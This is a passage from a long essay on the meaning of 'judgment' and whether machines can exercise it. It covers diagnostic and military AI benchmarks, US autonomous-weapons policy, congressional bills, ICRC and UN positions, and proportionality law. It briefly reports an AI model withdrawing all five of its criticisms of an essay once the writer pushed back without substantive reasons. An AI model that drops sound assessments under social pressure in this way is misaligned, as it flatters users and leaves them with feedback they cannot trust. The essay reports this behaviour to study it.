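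They could answer that doubting *p* is just more prediction. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, that the satellites always detect it, and that they give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. In 100,000 nights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real warning, so a warning has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. On this view, Petrov's distrust was a better prediction than the system's, and his judgment, in their sense, was only the value he put on avoiding a war.

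This is a good reply where someone knows the error rates, but Petrov had a new system and no such figures. Whoever makes the second prediction also has to decide whether to trust it, and that series of decisions has to stop somewhere, as it did with Kant's rules. It is also impossible to put a probability on a cause that has not occurred to anyone making the prediction.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, partly accept the objection. They now separate *payoff judgment*, knowing which action to take in a given situation, from *opportunity judgment*, the ability to spot something worth starting or improving. In their medical example, a doctor with good payoff judgment is more likely to identify a treatment for a diagnosed illness, so payoff judgment now includes having an option as well as valuing it. Once a treatment is available, the decision to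 give it depends on the same kind of threshold as the decision to strike. Opportunity judgment covers noticing a way to improve a design, but it doesn't obviously cover noticing that a warning may be false.

The Economist's *A question of judgment* (2020) raises the opposite possibility, that much of what people admire as good judgment is unconscious skill at spotting cues. On Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, that skill would be prediction, and the admired person might have no special judgment. Most people would credit an experienced nurse with good judgment for noticing an infection before a blood test detects it, so the definition is far from ordinary usage. Economists can define a word as they like for a model, but we can't learn from their definition what others mean when they ask for human judgment.

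### What each definition is good for

Broadly defined, judgment is the ability to assess a situation and reach a conclusion where no rule determines the answer. This definition is the best guide to when judgment is needed, and it covers both Petrov's doubt about the satellites and the commanders' disagreement about civilians. But it doesn't help improve anyone's judgment.

The five parts can help an instructor work out whether a lieutenant lacks facts or practice, or never stops to question a first impression. Each problem needs different training. Likierman's list suits people who decide in meetings and have to defend the decision later. London Business School reports that he submitted it in 2019 to a government review of auditing in Britain and suggested that the profession needed a more formal way to define and assess judgment. An auditor could use the list's six elements to record whom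 they consulted and which alternatives they considered.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition is the best of these for dividing work between people and machines, and for exposing disagreements about values that would otherwise look like disagreements about facts. They expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to do better in strategy and command, where data are poor and goals are disputed. After a strike has killed a civilian, their definition can also help investigators ask whether the commander set the threshold too low or received a bad estimate of *p*. If the estimate was bad, investigators should look at the commander's experience and whether anyone checked that the reports were independent to learn why the commander believed it.

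## Can a machine exercise judgment?

Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can judge, but they don't argue for it. People who do argue for it usually make one of two claims. The first is that machines can't match the results of human judgment, so they will misread a scan or shoot the wrong person more often than a good doctor or soldier would. Experiments can test this claim, and a program that diagnosed better than every doctor in the country would refute it, at least for diagnosis. The second is that a machine could match those results and still not be judging, because judging involves something that performance scores don't measure. The diagnostic program would not refute this claim.

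### Calculating, choosing and caring

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. These reactions alarmed him, and he explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

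Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his narrow sense, means calculating which option scores best, given a goal and a way of scoring the options. A program can do that. Choosing is the product of judgment and draws on what a person has lived through and cares about. For example, a chess program decides on a move, while a player who resigns a winnable game to get to a daughter's school play makes a choice.

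Weizenbaum saw no upper limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but he expected its intelligence to remain alien to human concerns because it would never have a human body or childhood. He concluded that some work should stay with people however able machines became.

His distinction is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's, since choosing settles what the outcomes are worth. But the objection that a machine only calculates is weaker than it looks. A physiologist could in principle describe a person's choice entirely as electrical and chemical signals between brain cells, and that wouldn't show that the person chose nothing. Describing a computer's work as arithmetic doesn't show that it chooses nothing, either. The argument that a machine lacks a human childhood is stronger, but it shows only that a machine's choices might be strange to us.

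In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who also trained as a computer scientist, distinguished judgment from "reckoning", his term for what computers do. He granted that they reckon superbly, but defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". To judge that a man is helpless, someone has to understand that the man is distinct from their picture of him, and that the picture is wrong if it doesn't match him. They also have to care whether the picture is right. Smith took this last requirement from the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn".

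If target-recognition software wrongly labels the crawling man a combatant with a probability of 0.93, the people who use it have made a mistake about a man. On Smith's view the software has not, because only its users take the number to be about a man. Petrov did what Smith asks of a judge when he rejected a warning of a nuclear attack with five missiles because the situation it described made no sense.

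Smith set a high standard for judgment, which people with automation bias fail to meet. He claimed that AI's existing methods were not leading to machine judgment, but he did not say it was impossible.

Critics can reply that engineers already build systems that compare sensors and lower their confidence estimates when the readings conflict. That looks like holding a picture answerable to the world, and if it isn't, Smith needs to say what is missing without just repeating the word "care". His best reply is that caring changes conduct, because someone who cares about being right keeps checking without being asked and doesn't drop a sound view under pressure. If so, his claim is partly about results.

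There is slight evidence on the point about pressure. *Why AI Will Never Have Good Taste* (The Algorithmic Bridge, 2026) describes how its writer sent the essay to Anthropic's model Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in it. When the writer pushed back with "arguments and vibes", the model withdrew all five. This is one conversation, and withdrawing the criticisms was correct if the flaws were imaginary. But a reviewer who cared whether the flaws were real would presumably have defended at least one, or not have raised all five.

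### Does "uncodifiable" mean "cannot be automated"?

The philosophical argument that people most often use against machine judgment starts from McDowell's thesis that no set of rules captures what a good person knows. Wood and Rebera give a version of it. They hold that humans can appreciate and respond to situations in ways machines cannot, and that these capacities are uncodifiable. If they were codifiable, they add, engineers could have coded them into the machines, and probably would have. Set out in full, the inference needs three steps:

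1. Nobody can write out what a person of good judgment knows as a complete set of rules.
2. A machine can do only what somebody has written out for it as rules.
3. So no machine can do what a person of good judgment does.

The second step fairly described most software in 1979, when McDowell published his argument, but it is false of systems that learn from data, such as the neural networks Brown described. Nobody has written down rules for recognising a familiar face, which was Polanyi's example, yet phones now unlock when they recognise their owner's face. Wood and Rebera, who write about systems that learn, call them opaque partly because training leaves them having "self-determined a portion of their programs".

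Their remark about coding doesn't fill the gap, because they take machines' lack of an ability as a sign that the ability can't be codified. Using that uncodifiability to prove that machines lack the ability would be circular.

Training arguably does codify the skill, since a trained network is itself a very long program, even if no human could have written it. McDowell hasn't shown that judgment is uncodifiable in that sense. He was discussing principles that one person could state and another could apply. His argument doesn't rule out a finite physical system that produces good judgments, and a human brain seems to be one.

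So the inference still needs a reason why learning from examples would fail as well. Wood and Rebera suggest one when they argue that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They cite "naked soldier" cases, in which someone has a lawful target in their sights but hesitates because the man is bathing or enjoying the sun. George Orwell described the best-known case. In the Spanish Civil War he had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because the trousers made him see the man as a fellow creature and not as one of the Fascists he had come to shoot.

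The example is a good one, but Orwell hadn't been trained to consider a soldier's trousers either. Nobody learns about every relevant factor in advance, so what matters is how well they handle unfamiliar ones. Wood and Rebera make a stronger point, that something important can stop people even when they aren't looking for it. Orwell was looking for targets, yet he held his fire when he saw a man holding up his trousers. A system trained to find targets has no reason to see the trousers as grounds for holding fire, unless its training also rewarded noticing when not to shoot.

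Weizenbaum's point about human childhood can also serve as the missing premise. Perhaps Orwell saw a fellow creature because he knew from his own life how it feels to be caught with his trousers down. If that response requires such experience, a machine can't have it. But a machine might still learn from enough examples that people tend to spare men in this position, and do the same. It would then hold fire for the wrong reason, or for no reason. The premise therefore supports the claim that machines don't really judge, but gives little support to the claim about results.

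The most promising premise is that a system that learns from examples needs feedback on whether its answers are right or wrong, and for some judgments no reliable source of feedback exists. This premise is narrower than the one Wood and Rebera want, because it rules out automation by learning only for some tasks.

### Two views of what the machine leaves out

Ramos argues that "AI computes; it does not judge": software compares an array of pixels with patterns it has learned and gives a probability, whereas a soldier sees a child and tries to work out what the child is doing. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in open sea or structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. In close combat on the ground, Ramos thinks no amount of extra data or computing power will make up for the lack of judgment, and rejects the view that the problem is temporary, which Ramos associates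 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, once thought much the same. In 2014 a commission he chaired concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* (2026), he says he has changed his mind. A person deciding whether to strike has to ask whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians may die, and whether there is time to wait. Omand calls these weighted trade-offs rather than "mystical intuitions", and thinks a machine could apply weights that commanders had set. The weights would be "explicit, logged and auditable", unlike a decision made in three seconds under fire, and investigators could hold the commander who set the weights responsible.

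Omand doesn't think machines would be moral agents in any full sense. He in effect accepts that they don't really judge, but denies that this matters as long as human moral reasoning shaped what they do.

Omand and Ramos are mostly discussing different parts of the threshold calculation, in which a commander strikes if the probability *p* that the target is real is high enough, given the values *B* and *C* of being right and wrong. Omand is right that a machine can record *B* and *C*. If a commander sets *C* at 9 times *B*, an investigator can read the number in the log and call it too low. Ramos is talking about *p*, which comes from a trained network. An investigator who reads *p* = 0.93 in the log cannot tell from it why the network produced 0.93 and not 0.4. So Omand's audit would work well for the values a human supplied but badly for the probability the machine estimated. He also blurs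 this distinction when he says that humans might encode their moral reasoning through training. An investigator can inspect values that a commander types in, but moral reasoning that a network learned from examples is as opaque as the rest of the network.

Omand expects machines to make fewer errors than people, but his article gives no figures, and he admits that a crowded city is much harder than a declared minefield. Ramos's main evidence is a firefight that the humans misjudged, though Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome. Neither shows how often a machine and a person would be right about the same scene, so we have to look at other work for that.

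### Diagnosing a patient

Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and published the study in *Science*. The system, MAI-DxO, starts with only the patient's first complaint. Several AI agents, playing different roles in a medical team, discuss possible diagnoses, ask questions and order tests, and then settle on an answer. Generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases and could use reference materials.

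According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), Microsoft's system was right 83.2 per cent of the time on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians were right 36.1 per cent of the time. On 325 emergency cases, the system was right 80.3 per cent of the time and the physicians 46.8 per cent. The tests the system ordered would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

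These gaps are large, and choosing the next question for a patient with an unclear complaint is judgment on almost any ordinary definition. But the comparison favours the software in several ways. Hospitals give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, and the study included neither (UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*). In an earlier version of the test in 2025, Microsoft barred the doctors from using search engines or textbooks and from consulting colleagues, and they got 19.9 per cent right (The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). Doctors with reference materials scored much higher in the new study, so access to colleagues might raise their score again.

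The emergency patients had all been admitted to hospital, so the set left out everyone a doctor rightly sent home. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the official diagnoses are wrong that often, some of the answers marked wrong on both sides were probably right. When a patient's file didn't contain a test result, the simulation could make one up.

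Most of the agent team's ability came from the general-purpose model rather than from the team's design. UA.News, following a TechCrunch report, gives a score of 78.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 working alone from a short prompt. The team therefore added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000, from $8,400.

The study scored only the diagnosis, but the emergency doctor also had to weigh the 70-year-old patient's wish to go home against a forty-minute drive and an empty house. Still, diagnosis is what most people have in mind when they praise a doctor's judgment, and the claim that machines can't match human results in diagnosis is now hard to defend. Microsoft plans a trial at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care.

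### Planning an air battle

The US Air Force has compared software with human battle staff in a series of exercises called DASH. In the second exercise, in 2025, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the staff took about sixteen minutes to produce three, Breaking Defense reported. A general involved cautioned that not all of the software's plans were workable. The errors were subtle, such as relying on a type of sensor that would not work in the weather.

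The Air Force's account of the third exercise was more favourable. It rated 97 per cent of the software's options as workable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the options from human staff, who took about nineteen minutes. The comparison used only the best of several companies' products, which makes the software look better, and no one flew the plans against a real enemy. Still, options are one of Likierman's six elements of good judgment, and here software produced them far faster than trained staff did, and the Air Force's evaluators approved most of them.

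### Choosing between research proposals

Software has done much worse in a test of research judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested whether AI models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They had an AI model write 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

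At first, one researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the discussion 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. For preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion, the figure was 68 per cent. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preferences on the remaining 92 pairs 77 per cent of the time.

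Fable 5, an earlier model than the one in the essay about taste, scored highest of the 19 models, at 60 per cent, and the lowest scored about 41 per cent. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 did only just better than guessing, and the differences among the other models mean very little. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

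The models' errors resemble some familiar human ones. Swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt well, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. The lieutenant with the sanitation kit made a similar mistake by answering the easier question. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some, but often they seemed to learn only which techniques a particular researcher liked.

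The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including individual scoring and discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that this was enough time for people or models to form a considered opinion.

A deeper problem is that the benchmark measures agreement with the researchers, and nobody has carried out the 135 projects to see which would have been worth doing. Discussion and confidence made the researchers agree more, but Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that neither guarantees that they were right. Researchers at this stage of a career have also had little feedback on which proposals succeed. A model that disagreed with them could in principle have better taste, but that is unlikely because the models' choices are sensitive to the order of the proposals, which has no bearing on their quality.

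### Where somebody can check the answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where someone can reliably check the answer, and its performance on open-ended ones. Research on AI safety shows this difference within a single field. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. In the same month, the models in *TASTE* could hardly tell which safety research was worth doing.

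| Task | What settles which answer is right | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing measured faults in an AI model | Scores on benchmarks | Software |
| Naming the disease in a difficult case | The diagnosis on file | Software |
| Listing options in a simulated air battle | The evaluators' opinion | Software, by speed and later by quality |
| Choosing between research proposals | Other researchers' preferences | People |

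Training explains much of the pattern. A system attempts a task, a checker marks it, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Engineers can repeat this millions of times if the checker is a computer program. Such training meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, and a machine can get its practice in days. Brown's logic students had no rule for choosing the next step in a proof, but computers can check proofs, and models have learned to find steps that nobody had thought of. Machines have been acquiring skills like this one, which can be impossible to write down as rules but produce results that are easy to check.

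The table also shows the limits of the explanation. Evaluators had to use their own judgment to mark the air battle plans, but the software still did well. For software to do well, it may be enough that competent people agree on a good answer when they see one, as officers do about a sensor that doesn't work in fog, even if no program could check it. The researchers in *TASTE* had no such agreement to begin with.

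Ordinary work falls somewhere between the two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An employer can usually tell good work from bad, but only by reading it with its purpose in mind, which is slow and hard to turn into a score.

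Commentary on the newest models describes a similar gap. Biologists who tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 on difficult assignments found it extremely useful, and 13 of the 16 people in one exercise said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But Anthropic's own report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. The blogger also writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one person's impression, but it fits the poor results in Wang's rerun. In terms of the five parts, such a model would be strong on knowledge and weak on intent, or at least on understanding someone else's intent.

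People do not necessarily do well at tasks that machines do badly. Tetlock's experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts, which are very open-ended. When nobody can check the answers, it is hard to show that people or machines are good at a task, and calling it a matter of human judgment may hide the fact that people are guessing.

Judging the crawling man's intent is one of the tasks that are hard to check, because shooting him destroys the evidence. An army could make the answers checkable in training. Actors could play wounded fighters, some secretly told to go for the weapon and others to look for cover, and a machine could learn from recordings of thousands of these scenes, with every answer marked. It might well become better than most soldiers at judging a crawling man's intent, just as software has outdone most doctors at diagnosing disease from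 a file. But the actors would use only the tricks that the trainers had thought of. An enemy who learned which movements the machine treated as harmless would teach his men to crawl that way, and the patrol would take casualties even though the machine still scored well on the recordings.

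## What do law and policy mean by "human judgment"?

An army would still have to follow policies that require human judgment even if its software could assess wounded men better than most soldiers can. The best known of these policies, an American one, makes no exception for machines that outperform people. It also does not define judgment, so diplomats and lawmakers have had to argue over what would satisfy it.

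### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. A department official described the 2023 version as "a clarification, not a major change". Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive uses this phrase five times, but its 17-entry glossary, which defines "operator", has no entry for "judgment". The directive also doesn't list the levels or explain when a level is appropriate.

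The rule is also about design, so a weapon complies if it lets people exercise judgment, whether or not they do. The closest thing to a duty to exercise judgment is in the Department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. Under those principles, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The directive sets requirements that officials can check instead of defining human judgment. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must make sense to a trained operator and show what the system is doing. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment with that system.

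Suppose the army wanted a gun that could guard an outpost and fire on people without an operator choosing each target. The gun would need a full review, because the directive's lighter rules for some operator-supervised defensive weapons cover only those that attack materiel, such as incoming missiles. Three senior officials would have to approve the gun before formal development, and three before the army could field it. Each time, they would have to verify that it allowed appropriate levels of human judgment, but the directive contains no test for this. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for human judgment would still apply, but the senior officials would not have verified that the gun met it.

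### Why the United States prefers "judgment" to "control"

Many governments would rather require "meaningful human control", a phrase that British campaigners put forward in 2013. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats explained why they resisted this wording. They argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little if any judgment over the use of force, if they simply press a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike.

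They also worried that "control" would suggest handling the weapon manually, which can make an attack less accurate. On the American view, a pilot who picks out a tank has already made the judgment, and the missile's guidance carries it out. Steering the missile by hand adds no judgment, and the pilot may hit a nearby house instead. Because computers do some tasks better than people, the diplomats thought no single level of human judgment could be right for every weapon.

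The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, has come closest to defining the phrase. It says human judgment over force means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. On that reading, an officer who chose in the morning where and for how long a weapon could search has exercised judgment, even if nobody saw the target before the weapon struck it.

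The example of the reflexive operator shows that control is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Suppose the officer chose the area carefully, and twenty minutes later a school bus broke down in the middle of it. The officer's new judgment would be useless without some way to stop the weapon. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and nobody can do that with a weapon they can't reach. The directive partly addresses this by requiring clear procedures for switching functions off.

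Neither phrase is precise. Paul Lushenko, who studies military technology, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that both are open to interpretation, and that the argument that engineers can build human checks into a weapon's design makes them even harder to define. Tsotniashvili, another critic the journal quotes, thinks "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". That may be true, but a vague rule can also survive changes in technology that would make a precise one obsolete.

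### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required an annual review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* by the Washington think tank CSIS.

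The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant either. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December no new text was publicly known. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest public version, and it is unknown whether the update will keep the phrase about human judgment.

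Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) feared that a hasty update would cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might trick badly tested weapons into such incidents so that host countries would expel American forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment over force. He did not ask in any of his six questions what that judgment consists of.

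In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets. Officials may apply the directive more strictly than its text requires, in which case a new edition could easily add the stricter rule.

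Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Armies do want reliable weapons, but reliability is different from judgment, since a gun that fired every time at anyone crawling towards a rifle would be reliable.

### What Congress may add

A directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The advocacy group ARI made this point in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which was about the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. ARI also complained that the phrase is undefined.

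In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase into its version of the act for fiscal year 2027. The Department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). This is stronger than the directive's central rule because it requires people to use their judgment, while the directive's rule requires only weapons that let them. The bill would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026).

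Liang describes the bill as an attempt to elaborate the principle. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. NOTUS objects that the bill still doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions are fair, since the requirements cover what the system must make possible but not what the operator should consider before letting it fire.

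Parts of the list come from a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It has a section headed "Requirement for human judgment in autonomous weapon systems", but the requirements under that heading don't mention judgment. They call for "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency" in three ways:

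1. Understanding the setting in which the weapon operates, through training and good design.
2. Supervising, intervening in or ending the use of force.
3. Ensuring that the weapon's use complies with the law.

This is more informative than anything in the directive, but a qualification weakens the second item, which requires that people be able to supervise and intervene "when appropriate given system design". The rule is meant to limit how engineers design weapons, but the qualification makes it depend on the design they choose. A manufacturer could argue that its missile was never designed to be called back.

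A draft U.S. Senate (2026) bill that Senator Chris Coons posted would require the defense secretary to classify every autonomous weapon and AI capability, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to American personnel and civilians. Officials would then have to choose a level for each weapon, which the directive does not explicitly require.

The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it also covers AI that isn't a weapon. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so software that only recommends targets to a headquarters can fall outside it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee wanted guidelines for AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. If an officer approves a strike mainly because software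 proposed it, the software has affected the officer's judgment whether or not it counts as a weapon.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed. *Defense Readout* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and lawmakers start again under Democratic committee leaders. Jack Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. He and Coons wrote the bill that much of the Senate text is based on.

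### Britain, Australia and the Red Cross

The British government's 2022 defence strategy for AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. "Involvement" is a weaker word than "judgment", since a technician who loads the weapon is involved in its use. In practice, the British and American policies would probably allow much the same weapons, because each depends on what someone considers appropriate.

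Australia prefers the term "control", which it uses to cover more than the direct operation of a weapon. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, it described a "system of control" with many stages, from legal review and design to training, the orders for a mission and evaluation afterwards. This is a realistic account of how armies restrain force, and it recognises the role of the engineer who decided years earlier what the weapon would treat as a target. The risk is that people at each stage rely on those at another to catch mistakes, so a weapon could pass through every stage without anyone having considered whether it would recognise a wounded man.

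The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which the Geneva Conventions give a role in protecting the victims of war, wants firmer limits. In May 2021 it recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on use where civilians are present, and on the time, area and scale of use. These limits are meant partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time.

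Under that wording, an American commander has to judge "the use of force", which could mean a whole morning's operation with twenty weapons. The ICRC wants someone to judge each attack. It argues that a person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike, so a general decision to use force may not include any judgment about the people the weapon hits. Lawyers disagree about how large a single attack can be, which leaves some room to reconcile the two views.

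The ICRC would ban the gun at the outpost because it targets people. The United States would let senior officials approve it. Under the British policy, whether it was allowed would depend on who was watching it and what limits they had set.

### The wording of the UN talks

Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 it produced elements for a future agreement. Its drafts arrived at the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" is the American term, "control" is the one most other governments wanted, and "context-appropriate" matches Britain's wording. The drafts linked the phrase to limits on a weapon's targets and on how long, how widely and at what scale it may operate, much like the ICRC's.

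The word "and" could be the most important part of the phrase. If a weapon needs both judgment and control, the reflexive operator fails the requirement for lack of judgment, and the officer with the school bus in the search area fails it for lack of control. A rule that required only one would allow one of these cases. But "context-appropriate" qualifies both terms, so a government could argue that in the open sea, for example, very little of either is appropriate. The convention's members decide by consensus, so it is hard to remove a loophole that even one member wants to keep.

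In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed to develop an instrument by 2028 but did not settle whether it will be binding. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons would have precedents in the convention, including a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. A non-binding text would be closer in status to the American directive, which governments can follow or revise as they like.

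### What a reasonable commander would have concluded

The proportionality rule already binds armies, and it requires judgment, though it doesn't use the word. Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies the ground floor of an apartment block. The commander's staff expect a strike to kill six residents and cut off an enemy brigade's communications for a day. Better software might improve both estimates, but even accurate estimates wouldn't settle whether six deaths are excessive for a day's disruption, because there is no common unit for measuring both.

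In the threshold calculation, this is the question of how large *C*, the cost of civilian harm, should be compared with *B*, the value of a successful strike. The law implies that some values of *C* are too low but gives no figure. Armies sometimes use a number to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for air strikes that they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. This rule left open whether 29 deaths were excessive for a particular target.

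Courts and investigators have no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so they have asked what a certain kind of person would have concluded. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the year before. It found proportionality hard to apply because the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values", and thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian harm and military advantage differently. It suggested using the values of a "reasonable military commander". The committee expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases but acknowledged room for argument in close ones.

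The tribunal's judges described the person slightly differently in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, a general in the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This person doesn't have to be a commander, which matters because a commander's experience may help in estimating what a strike will achieve, but there is less reason to think it makes someone better at valuing civilian lives.

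Both versions judge a decision by what the attacker could have known. A well-known precedent concerns destruction rather than proportionality. In autumn 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they didn't. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the destruction charge in 1948, though it convicted him of other crimes. It accepted that the destruction had been unnecessary, but found that he could honestly have believed it was necessary, given how things looked at the time. In Brown's terms, the tribunal assessed whether his judgment was rational rather than whether it was true.

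The standard is circular in the same way as Aristotle's. A proportionate attack is one that a reasonable commander would have thought proportionate, and a reasonable commander is partly someone who doesn't launch disproportionate attacks. Courts reduce the problem by looking at evidence from outside the case, such as military manuals and other officers' testimony. This works as long as the profession's habits are sound, but if a whole army came to accept thirty deaths for a minor target, its officers would testify that this was normal.

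A person who uses an autonomous weapon has to reach this conclusion before the attacks happen. A commander who sends a weapon to search an empty stretch of road for ten minutes can estimate the civilian harm quite well. If the weapon searches for ten hours, the estimate may be out of date long before the weapon fires, because farmers and buses will have started using the road. The best argument for limits on time and area is that they keep the situation the weapon meets close to the one the commander judged. Such limits appear in the ICRC's position and, more loosely, in the American directive. Artillery officers also judge in advance, but their shells land within minutes, which leaves less time for the situation to change.

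The crawling man is a different kind of case, because proportionality does not come into it if there are no civilians near him.

### Which of the five parts do the texts require?

No text mentions all five parts, but most of the provisions depend on at least one of them. The UN and British phrases are too general to compare in this way.

| Text | Knowledge | Experience and instinct | Reflection | Intent |
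|---|---|---|---|---|
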